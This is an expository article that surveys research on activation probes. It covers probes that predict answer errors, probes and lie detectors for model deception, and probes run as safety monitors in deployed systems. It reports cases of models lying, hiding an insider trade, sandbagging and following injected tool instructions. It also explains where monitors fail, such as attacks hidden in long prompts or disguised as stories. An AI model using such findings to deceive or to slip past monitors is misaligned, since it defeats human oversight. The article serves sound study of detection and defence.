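Huang and colleagues also trained probes on "background" features, which don't carry the causal variable. These usually did worse than probes on the causal variable, but they still scored 0.812 and 0.837 on the altered city questions. When the name task was reworded, the background probe did better, scoring 0.749 against 0.665 for the probe on the causal variable. Conversely, some early-layer features strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it gets the answer wrong.

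Many ordinary probes fail on unfamiliar data, largely because of their design. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They measured how well each probe's score picks out unreliable answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ordering. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data and one on the final layer scored 0.54. When the probes were trained only on several other tasks, the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 and the final-layer probe scored −0.14. Probes that averaged over all the tokens of the response also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than probes that read a single token. None of these design choices requires a causal experiment, and most make little difference on familiar data.

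Even so, output probability scored 0.57 on the same short answers, and only one probing method beat it under any shift, by 0.02 under the mildest one. On long answers, output probability was no better than chance, and the probes also fell close to chance outside their training data. Probes that Stacey and colleagues trained separately on each dataset still worked well. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between activations and correctness had changed.

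Campos and colleagues tested the causal methods on a more practical problem. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct, then predicted whether each verdict could be trusted. When the programming language changed, a value probe on Qwen's causal subspace beat output confidence by 0.09 AUROC and the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss, or when predictors trained on one set of programming problems were tested on another. The gain came from the subspace rather than the interventions, so the value probe achieved it with less compute.

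Campos and colleagues are cautious about the word "causal" here, because a swapped-in activation can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use, and several different subspaces may pass the same test. They also predicted whether the programs themselves were correct, and found that predictors often did well by recognizing hard problems. The predictors were much worse at telling a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem, which is what someone choosing between candidates needs.

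The attention heads that predicted the nesting rule without carrying it out are consistent with this. They only had to distinguish between models, which a side effect of learning a rule can do. Huang and colleagues were predicting which of one model's answers were wrong. A side effect can predict that only if it varies with the model's success on each question, even when the wording changes.

Huang and colleagues could work with one model instead of hundreds, but they had to know the steps of the task in advance and have a set of verified answers. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, the only step they could assume was choosing an option by its position. On the familiar versions of those questions, no causal method beat confidence. For an open-ended request, it may be impossible to write down the steps.

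### How much of a probe's score is confidence

Huang and colleagues treated confidence as an alternative to the probes. Confidence can also explain why a probe succeeds, because a model's activations reflect it, and a probe trained to find errors may mostly be measuring it. Such a probe can still predict errors, but it adds little to the confidence score the model already produces.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much is left once confidence is taken into account. The outcome was the model's *loss* on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Confidence was the probability of the model's favorite token. For a probe score *S*, loss *L* and confidence *C*, the correlation that remains after controlling for confidence is

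$$\rho_{SL\mid C}=\frac{\rho_{SL}-\rho_{SC}\,\rho_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{SC}^2)(1-\rho_{LC}^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe has a correlation of 0.5 with loss, while the model's confidence has a correlation of −0.6 with the probe and −0.7 with loss. After controlling for confidence, the correlation between the probe and loss is (0.5 − 0.42)/0.57, or about 0.14, so confidence accounts for most of the probe's apparent ability to predict the model's errors.

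Carmichael used rank correlations and also controlled for the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3 percent of the raw signal, ranging from 44 to 76 percent depending on the model. A small network trained on GPT-2's final layer could recover about half of the remaining signal. The rest, a correlation of 0.140, came only from the probe on the middle layers.

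These figures are for next-token prediction, so they do not show how much of Huang and colleagues' results can be explained by confidence. Huang and colleagues did not report whether combining their causal features with confidence improves predictions, which a developer would want to know before doing the extra runs.

### Models that lose the signal

A developer can't simply copy a probe's weights from one model to another. The models' activations may differ in length, and even when they don't, separate training runs can store the same information in different directions. At best, the method carries over, and the developer can train a new probe in the same way.

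Carmichael found that this works for some models and not others. The Pythia models share a training method but differ in size and shape. The remaining correlation was between 0.100 and 0.106 in the three that have 24 layers with 16 heads each, and between 0.208 and 0.382 in six others. In those three models, no layer gave a clearly better result, and more flexible probes helped only slightly. In the Llama family, the remaining correlation was 0.286 for the 1-billion-parameter model but 0.091 and 0.093 for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, so a developer who validated the method on the smallest model would have been wrong to assume it worked on the larger ones.

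The signal was present early in training. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, it was 0.314 after 1,000 steps and fell to 0.106 by the end, while the model steadily improved at predicting text. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia of the same width also lost the signal partway through but recovered it, finishing at 0.246. It is unknown why only the smaller model recovered the signal.

The paper's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093, so training must matter too. Within Pythia, the models that lost the signal are the only ones with 24 layers and also the only ones with 16 heads, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of layer count and head count. A low score also doesn't mean that a model has no useful signals. Huang and colleagues' probes reached 0.955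 on familiar price questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, although those probes predicted a different outcome and the study did not control for confidence.

Where the signal remains, its practical value looks small. Carmichael reports that a probe trained on Wikipedia text, when it flags 20 percent of cases, catches about one in eight question-answering errors that confidence misses. But any second monitor that flags different cases will catch some extra errors by luck. On GPT-2's next-token errors, the probe caught 14.9 percent that confidence had missed, while random flagging would have caught 13.0 percent. The question-answering tasks have no such baseline. On false statements that read naturally, the probe was close to chance in all three models tested.

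### Reading an open model to explain a closed one

Outsiders usually cannot train a probe on a commercial model because the company does not release its activations. They might instead study an open model and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do on eleven models, including GPT-4o and other closed ones. "Surrogate" here means a stand-in for a model, not for an outcome.

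The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, it measured how strongly a model favored one answer over the other and how much deleting each sentence on its own shifted that preference. For a typical pair of models, the r² between their preferences was 0.718, but it was only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models can therefore give the same answers while relying on different parts of the text.

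Attention was misleading in a different way. Open models distributed their average attention across the text very similarly, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which deletions would affect another model's answer (0.002). The deletion results therefore don't support inferring that two models reason alike because they attend to the same sentences. Attention was averaged over many heads, so particular heads could still do better.

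Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises because the models mostly answer correctly. If two models both lean toward yes on true statements and no on false ones, their preferences will correlate across the whole set even if they don't correlate within either group. Among questions whose answer was "true", the figures were 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for deletions, and among "false" ones they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, and deletions agreed much more closely than preferences. An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over findings about a model's internals. The evidence supports "insufficient" well, but the reversal makes it doubtful that a close match in the strength of preferences is necessary.

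An open model can help predict which sentence of a passage matters most to a closed model, at least for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to make this prediction for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a simple method based on shared words and 29 percent for chance. On the remaining questions, it was right 47 percent of the time. An auditor can identify the questions where the predictions are more reliable by deleting sentences from Qwen's input, without access to GPT-4o's activations. Choosing the questions on which the open model was most confident did not improve the predictions for any of the twelve model pairs tested.

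## Probes that look for deception

Researchers can check a correctness probe against an answer key, but they can't identify deception this way, because a model can say something false by mistake or mislead people with true statements. Deception is still one of the behaviors people most want a probe to catch, since a model that deceives well may show no sign of it in its output.

### The Apollo probes

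Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published the best-known deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. One probe learned to tell whether a true statement about science followed an instruction to be honest or one to be dishonest. Each statement appeared after both instructions, so the probe could only learn differences that the instructions caused. A second probe learned from short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

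The probe scores each token in a new reply and uses the average as the reply's score. Its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across test settings that included hiding an insider trade and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for a threshold at which the probe would flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies, and reported that it caught 96 percent of deceptive replies in their role-play test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, UK AI Security Institute) found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. After this was corrected, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2 percent. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, so the probe would have flagged more than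 1 percent of ordinary replies.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive cases, even when its threshold is set correctly. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. With the false alarm rate set to 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a deceptive case with an honest one, but a monitor that must rarely give false alarms depends on how many deceptive cases score higher than nearly all the honest ones.

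Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not run the ablation or steering experiments needed to test whether the directions their probes read drive deceptive behavior. They also considered the probes' performance too weak for a robust defense against deception.

### What counts as deception

Chughtai and two colleagues at Google DeepMind later argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) that researchers lack the examples they need to test a deception probe. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label a reply as deceptive in this sense, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and may not be able to tell either from a transcript.

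Behavior can mislead people without being intended to. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly not fooled, it is probably acting from habit. Likewise, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a reflex. Researchers can vary the prompt to see whether the model's behavior depends on what the other person would believe, but they have to investigate each behavior separately.

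Role-play is another difficulty. Asking a model to play a liar is an easy way to collect lies, but the model may only be following instructions within a fiction. Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may be sincere.

Some researchers instead study lying, which they define as saying something one believes to be false. This definition avoids the question of motive, but researchers still have to show what the model believes. They usually do this by showing that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, which requires the answer key to be right. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the answer key for a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity. In this set, a reply counts as a lie if the model being tested answers correctly in neutral contexts but incorrectly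 in a harmful one. The checker's answers differed from the key for 34 percent of the replies labeled as lies and 13 percent of those labeled honest, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

Lies told on instruction are easy to label, but developers worry about the ones a model tells unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, eliciting unprompted lies with scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on unprompted deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. For detecting unprompted deception, the best AUROC from a probe trained on instructed deception was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on unprompted deception. Probes trained on instructed examples were also poor at identifying the type of unprompted deception.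 They recognized 16 percent of fabrications, compared with 92.5 percent for probes trained on unprompted examples.

A lie detector can score well on a test set made up mostly of instructed lies even if it does poorly on unprompted ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama-3.3-70B. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test set were unprompted, and the detector could barely tell those from truthful replies. If a detector ranked every instructed lie above every truthful reply and guessed at random on the unprompted lies, its AUROC would be (2,806 + 122/2)/2,928, which is also 0.98.

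### Other kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test lie detectors on several kinds of lie, some prompted and some trained into the model. In many settings, existing detectors had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5, which is chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed.)

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four parts of the benchmark to test probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for a general linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the model, and for a probe trained on the same kind of lie:

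| What the model lies about | General probe | Probe trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the specialized probes read activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?" Still, they show that the model's activations contained information that separated lies from honest replies in every set, even where the general probe failed. A score of 0.13 means that the probe rated the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie in 87 percent of pairs. Perhaps the probe gives a low deception score to a false claim not to know something hazardous because the claim resembles an appropriate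 refusal. On the multiple-choice questions, a general probe on an earlier layer scored 0.64 instead of 0.31.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about training data in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Their best single probe improved on the earlier approach by 0.032 AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved on it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, although tests on synthetic data suggested that someone who knew the type in advance could reach it. They recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match, but this helps little with kinds that nobody has anticipated.

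Cooney and colleagues went further in checking that their models were lying. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models that write out a hidden belief in their reasoning trace but deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when the user asks.

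The Apollo method, retrained for each model, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the same base models were told to lie, but only 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still usually ranked lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them well. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" had a higher balanced accuracy, 0.65. A separate language model that read the reasoning trace did best, at 0.82, though it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies they could verify in the trace.

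The training doesn't seem to explain the Apollo probe's failure, because the probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.5 when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to give an ordinary model the same gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training probably did make the lies harder for that probe to detect.

### Telltale text

A probe that scores only the model's reply can still pick up words from the prompt, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. If the prompt for every deceptive example contains an instruction to lie, the probe may be detecting the instruction.

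*Towards mitigating information leakage when evaluating safety monitors* (2025) tested whether a probe relies on text about deception by removing that text from what the probe reads, which lowered the probe's AUROC by as much as 30 percent. Probes also did worse on models fine-tuned to deceive without a prompt telling them to. Those models may differ from prompted ones in other ways, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, which shares an author with the 2025 study, warns that a probe tested on prompted deception may detect only signs of the prompting.

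A researcher can also give honest and deceptive replies the same prompt instead of removing text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from the default assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When each reply followed its own prompt, the Apollo probe trained on instructions had an AUROC of 0.862 on Llama 3.3 70B. When both replies followed the character's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438. The role-play probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819, and that of a probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

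A score below 0.5 suggests that the probe was following a cue that now went with the opposite label. Under a flat-earther's prompt, the truthful reply is also the one that disobeys the prompt. To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues asked simple questions along with a formatting rule. If the rule called for square brackets, the model's reply to 7 + 6 was either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Seven of the eight earlier probes they examined, and a variant of one of them, scored below 0.5 on this test. The eighth did not, but it ranked replies backward in several other tests.

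They then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give false answers, so that following instructions no longer implied telling the truth. It scored 0.976 when both replies followed the character's prompt. This is better evidence for the probe than its perfect scores on three tests of specific cues, because its training data was designed to help it pass those tests. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the same three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when the replies shared a prompt.

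In all these results, a character's false statement counts as a lie if the default assistant would contradict it. Someone trying to detect an intention to deceive might want a probe to ignore a role-played flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because the false statement can do the user the same harm whether or not the model intends to deceive.

The Apollo probes also fire when nobody is being deceived. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested them on sarcasm, games that allow only wrong answers, actors reciting a liar's lines and translations of deceptive sentences. The false-alarm rate was often high, so the probes partly detect falsehood or deception as a topic.

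### Controls a probe should beat

The most direct check for telltale text is to compare the probe with a **text-only baseline**, a classifier or language model that receives the same transcript but no activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing to detection, though the probe may take less compute to run.

Comparing a probe with a language-model judge is only fair if both draw on the same text. In the prompted-lying tests by Cooney and colleagues, the judge was given the reply and any reasoning trace, but not the system prompt. It outscored the Apollo probe on every model except Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write reasoning traces. On those four, the judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 and the probe between 0.74 and 0.84. The probe may have detected lying there, or it may have detected the instruction to lie, which the judge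 was not given.

Control labels test whether a probe is learning about the model or memorizing the probe's training data. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes that classify words. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so a probe could do well only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97 percent is much weaker evidence that the probe learned about the model.

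A simpler test is to shuffle the training labels. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies probes for detecting attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, reports AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52 after shuffling. This is good evidence that the real probes had not just memorized examples. It can't rule out that they relied on telltale text, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the text as well as to the model's internal state.

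A third control uses a **randomly initialized network**, which has the model's design but no training. It is named after a dead salmon that neuroscientists put in an MRI scanner and showed photographs of people in a 2009 study. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained version of BERT, an early language model. A simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

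A deception probe should do clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained copy. Even an untrained network turns different words into different activations, so a probe trained on its activations can probably learn which words go with praise in film reviews. Méloux and colleagues found that this comparison removed some false findings and made others look much smaller, but they call it a very low bar. A probe that only detects an instruction to lie might pass easily, because a trained model represents instructions far better than an untrained one.

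### Does a monitor need a causal test?

None of these controls involves changing the activations to see whether the model's behavior changes. *Case Study*, a critique of probing methods, argues that a measurement without an intervention lacks internal validity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise, even when the activations do not contain the property. Tiwari and colleagues found that their truth probe relied mostly on features that barely affected the model's answers, and they conclude that a probe's weights alone cannot establish causal relevance.

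These arguments count strongly against saying that a model uses what a probe detects, but less clearly against using the probe to flag replies. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* is an extreme case. It read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of Gemini. GLM's activations could not have caused Gemini's behavior, so the probe would completely fail a causal test, yet it detected falsification in the transcripts with an AUROC of 0.979.

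The direction that best detects a behavior is often not the one that best controls it. Luikham trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, and it barely predicted unprompted deception (AUROC 0.604). But steering against a direction derived from that same token made 86 percent of a small set of fabricated answers honest, compared with 35 percent for random directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for three behaviors including deception, logistic regression found better directions for detection, while the difference in average activations between examples with and without the behavior gave better directions for steering.

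A probe can also be useful for detection even if it can't be used to control the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes that predict when a model is about to make something up. Steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the errors in any of the models tested. The paper recommends pairing the probe with another response, such as declining to answer or looking the information up.

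Gupta and colleagues think the evidence needed depends on the claim. In their view, observed behavior can be enough to justify monitoring, and a probe can still be useful for detection even if steering fails. They would require causal evidence for a claim about why a model behaves as it does, and for a safety case that must hold when conditions change. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has this goal".

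For flagging deceptive replies, testing a probe on new kinds of lies, with any text that gives the lie away removed, seems more informative than testing whether its signal causes the deception. Such tests exposed all the known failures of the Apollo probes, and a successful steering experiment would not have revealed that the probes fire on sarcasm. Causal evidence matters more when nobody can collect examples of the behavior, because knowing how a signal produces the behavior is then one of the few reasons to expect the signal to appear in a new case.

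The strong hope concerns such cases, and Cooney and colleagues consider it far out of reach. After extensive tuning, their best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. None of the models had been trained to evade a probe. The researchers suggest contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch the lies, but the first team would have to prove that its models believe the opposite of what they say.

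## Probes that decide which requests get reviewed

Suppose a company runs a probe on a million conversations, 100 of which contain the behavior it wants to catch. The probe flags 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers receive 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

On a test set with 100 examples of the behavior and 100 without it, the same probe would produce 90 correct flags and one false one. Its AUROC is the same in both settings, and only the *base rate*, the share of cases that contain the behavior, has changed. If the base rate is π, the probe catches a share *t* of true cases, and it gives false alarms on a share *f* of the others, then

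$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half the flags in the million conversations to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent without the probe missing any more true cases. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it usually makes the probe miss more true cases.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

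In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the test conversations came from six outside datasets, including medical transcriptions. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test data.

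The probe performs about as well as a medium-sized language model used as a monitor, with roughly a millionth of the computation. It needs so little because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed while answering the user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, similarly found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model.

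At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, however, the best high-stakes probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. Half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes. If 5 percent were high-stakes in actual use, about 69 percent of the probe's flags would be correct, which might be good enough. If one in 10,000 were high-stakes, fewer than one in 200 flags would be correct.

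McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as a first filter. In their combined system, a language model also scores the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages the two scores. The combination beat either method alone, except with the strongest language model tested. The median is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases when half of the conversations are high-stakes, but if high-stakes conversations were rare, nearly every conversation near the median would be ordinary.

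### What AUROC hides about a small budget

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show why AUROC says little about a small review budget. Let *R*(*m*) be the share of all wrong answers that reviewers find by checking the most suspicious fraction *m* of answers, and let π be the share of answers that are wrong. Then

$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm=\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

For a given error rate, AUROC therefore depends on the average of *R*(*m*) over every possible budget. Performance when reviewers check 80 percent of answers counts as much as performance when they check 5 percent, although few organizations could afford to check 80 percent.

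Three open models solved math problems and then judged their own answers. Two scores were used to rank the answers for review. One was the probability the model gave to "YES" when asked whether an answer was correct, and the other came from a probe on attention-head activations at the same point. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, the AUROCs were 0.873 for the model's own score and 0.858 for the probe, a difference that could be due to chance. But when reviewers checked 5 percent of the answers, the probe found 40 percent of the errors and the model's own score found 31 percent.

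With 5 percent of answers checked, the probe found more errors than the model's own score in all six combinations of model and dataset. The smaller gains should be interpreted with care, because this budget limits how many errors reviewers can find. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4 percent of its harder problems wrong, so checking 5 percent of the answers could reveal at most 10.1 percent of the errors. The probe reached that limit, while the model's own score found 8.0 percent.

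Most of this advantage disappeared when Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one set of problems and used it on the other. The model's own score then had the higher AUROC in five of six comparisons. The two setups also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the new problems may not be the only reason for the drop.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retested the high-stakes data with a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. Each threshold was meant to keep false alarms at or below a chosen budget:

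| Monitor | AUROC | Caught with a 5% budget | Caught with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| Probe only | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| Both combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |

The AUROCs were almost the same, but with the 5 percent budget the combined monitor caught far more cases than the text classifier. With the 10 percent budget, the probe alone was no better than the text classifier. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the thresholds were stricter than intended by different amounts. With the 5 percent budget, the actual false-alarm rates were 0.3 percent for the text classifier, 1.0 percent for the probe and 0.7 percent for the combined monitor.

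A threshold set using few harmless examples tends to be too low, so the probe flags too many harmless conversations. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless conversations. If a threshold has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that all *n* conversations score at or below it is 0.95ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59, so the developer needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5 percent. With the same confidence, a limit of 1 percent requires 299 examples, and a limit of 0.01 percent requires about 30,000. The examples must also resemble the conversations the probe will later score.

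### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes built for commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs in Gemini. Because attacks are rare, the researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question less heavily than a missed attack, because these questions are hard to tell from requests for help with attacks and blocking a few of them is more acceptable.

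Long inputs caused the worst failures. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. If 1,000 tokens of a request score +2 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Using the highest token score instead avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain at least one high-scoring token. One probe that used the highest score gave false alarms on 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

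Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and gave false alarms on 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts. It missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error rate was lower than that of either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

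*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its reply. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to stop the reply. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of all exchanges to the second model, and the full system marked 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal.

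A second model can read 55,000 exchanges to find a handful of dangerous ones, which a human team could not do. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1 percent extra computation. Nobody knows how many exchanges in the traffic were dangerous, so the trial cannot show what share of them the system caught. The evidence on that comes from hired testers, who made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious weakness.

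The probe also improved on what a text classifier could do alone. On a collection of earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the combination weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked almost as well.

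### Detecting the request or predicting the behavior

The high-stakes and Gemini probes detect a property of the input, so a request for help with a cyberattack gets the same label whether the model complies or refuses. Anthropic's probe also covers the reply, but its label still describes only what the text contains, not why the model wrote it.

For this kind of monitor, it hardly matters whether the signal affects the model's behavior. The monitor is meant to detect a fact about what the user wrote, and changing the model's activations can't change that fact.

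A probe may also be unnecessary when it detects a property of the input. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the full text and the model's weights. A probe can still be useful because the model has already extracted that information, which a small text classifier may be unable to do.

Gao also tested monitors on a prediction task using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains planted instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. The monitors had to predict, just after the agent received this text, whether it would carry out the instructions. With a 5 percent budget, the main probe and a monitor that used only visible information each caught 2 of 38 cases. Combining them did not help. Another probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on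 individual attempts but caught none of the 38.

The thresholds also failed to carry over to the test cases, where those set for a 10 percent false-alarm rate produced 19 percent for the main probe and 20 percent for the visible-information monitor. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case. Repeated checks make a false-alarm budget much harder to meet. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, ten of them will produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. Anyone monitoring an agent that takes many steps therefore has to set the budget per task.

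### A perfect classifier that wastes its reviews

A probe that never confuses a violation with a permitted request can still choose the wrong cases to review. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) demonstrates this with a task in which an assistant built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct receives requests to act on files and other resources. The requests come in pairs that share an operation and a resource, but only one request in each pair is permitted. For example, a user might ask to delete a file in workspace A after granting access only to workspace B.

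The test contains 384 pairs of requests, 768 in total, and one request in each pair is unauthorized. A fixed rule blocks the 10 percent of requests with the highest scores, sends the next 10 percent to a reviewer and allows the rest, so it can act on at most about 150 of the 384 unauthorized requests. The *loss* adds up penalties for missed violations and unnecessary interventions, with a larger penalty for missing an unauthorized deletion than an unauthorized read.

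| Score used for ranking | Loss | Share of risk missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (allow everything) | 5.010 | 100% |
| Probe for authorization | 3.334 | 66.5% |
| Requested action only | 3.176 | 62.3% |
| Probe × severity | 2.155 | 42.9% |
| Text classifier × severity | 2.032 | 40.5% |
| Model's output score × severity | 1.744 | 34.7% |
| Ideal ranking | 1.740 | 34.6% |

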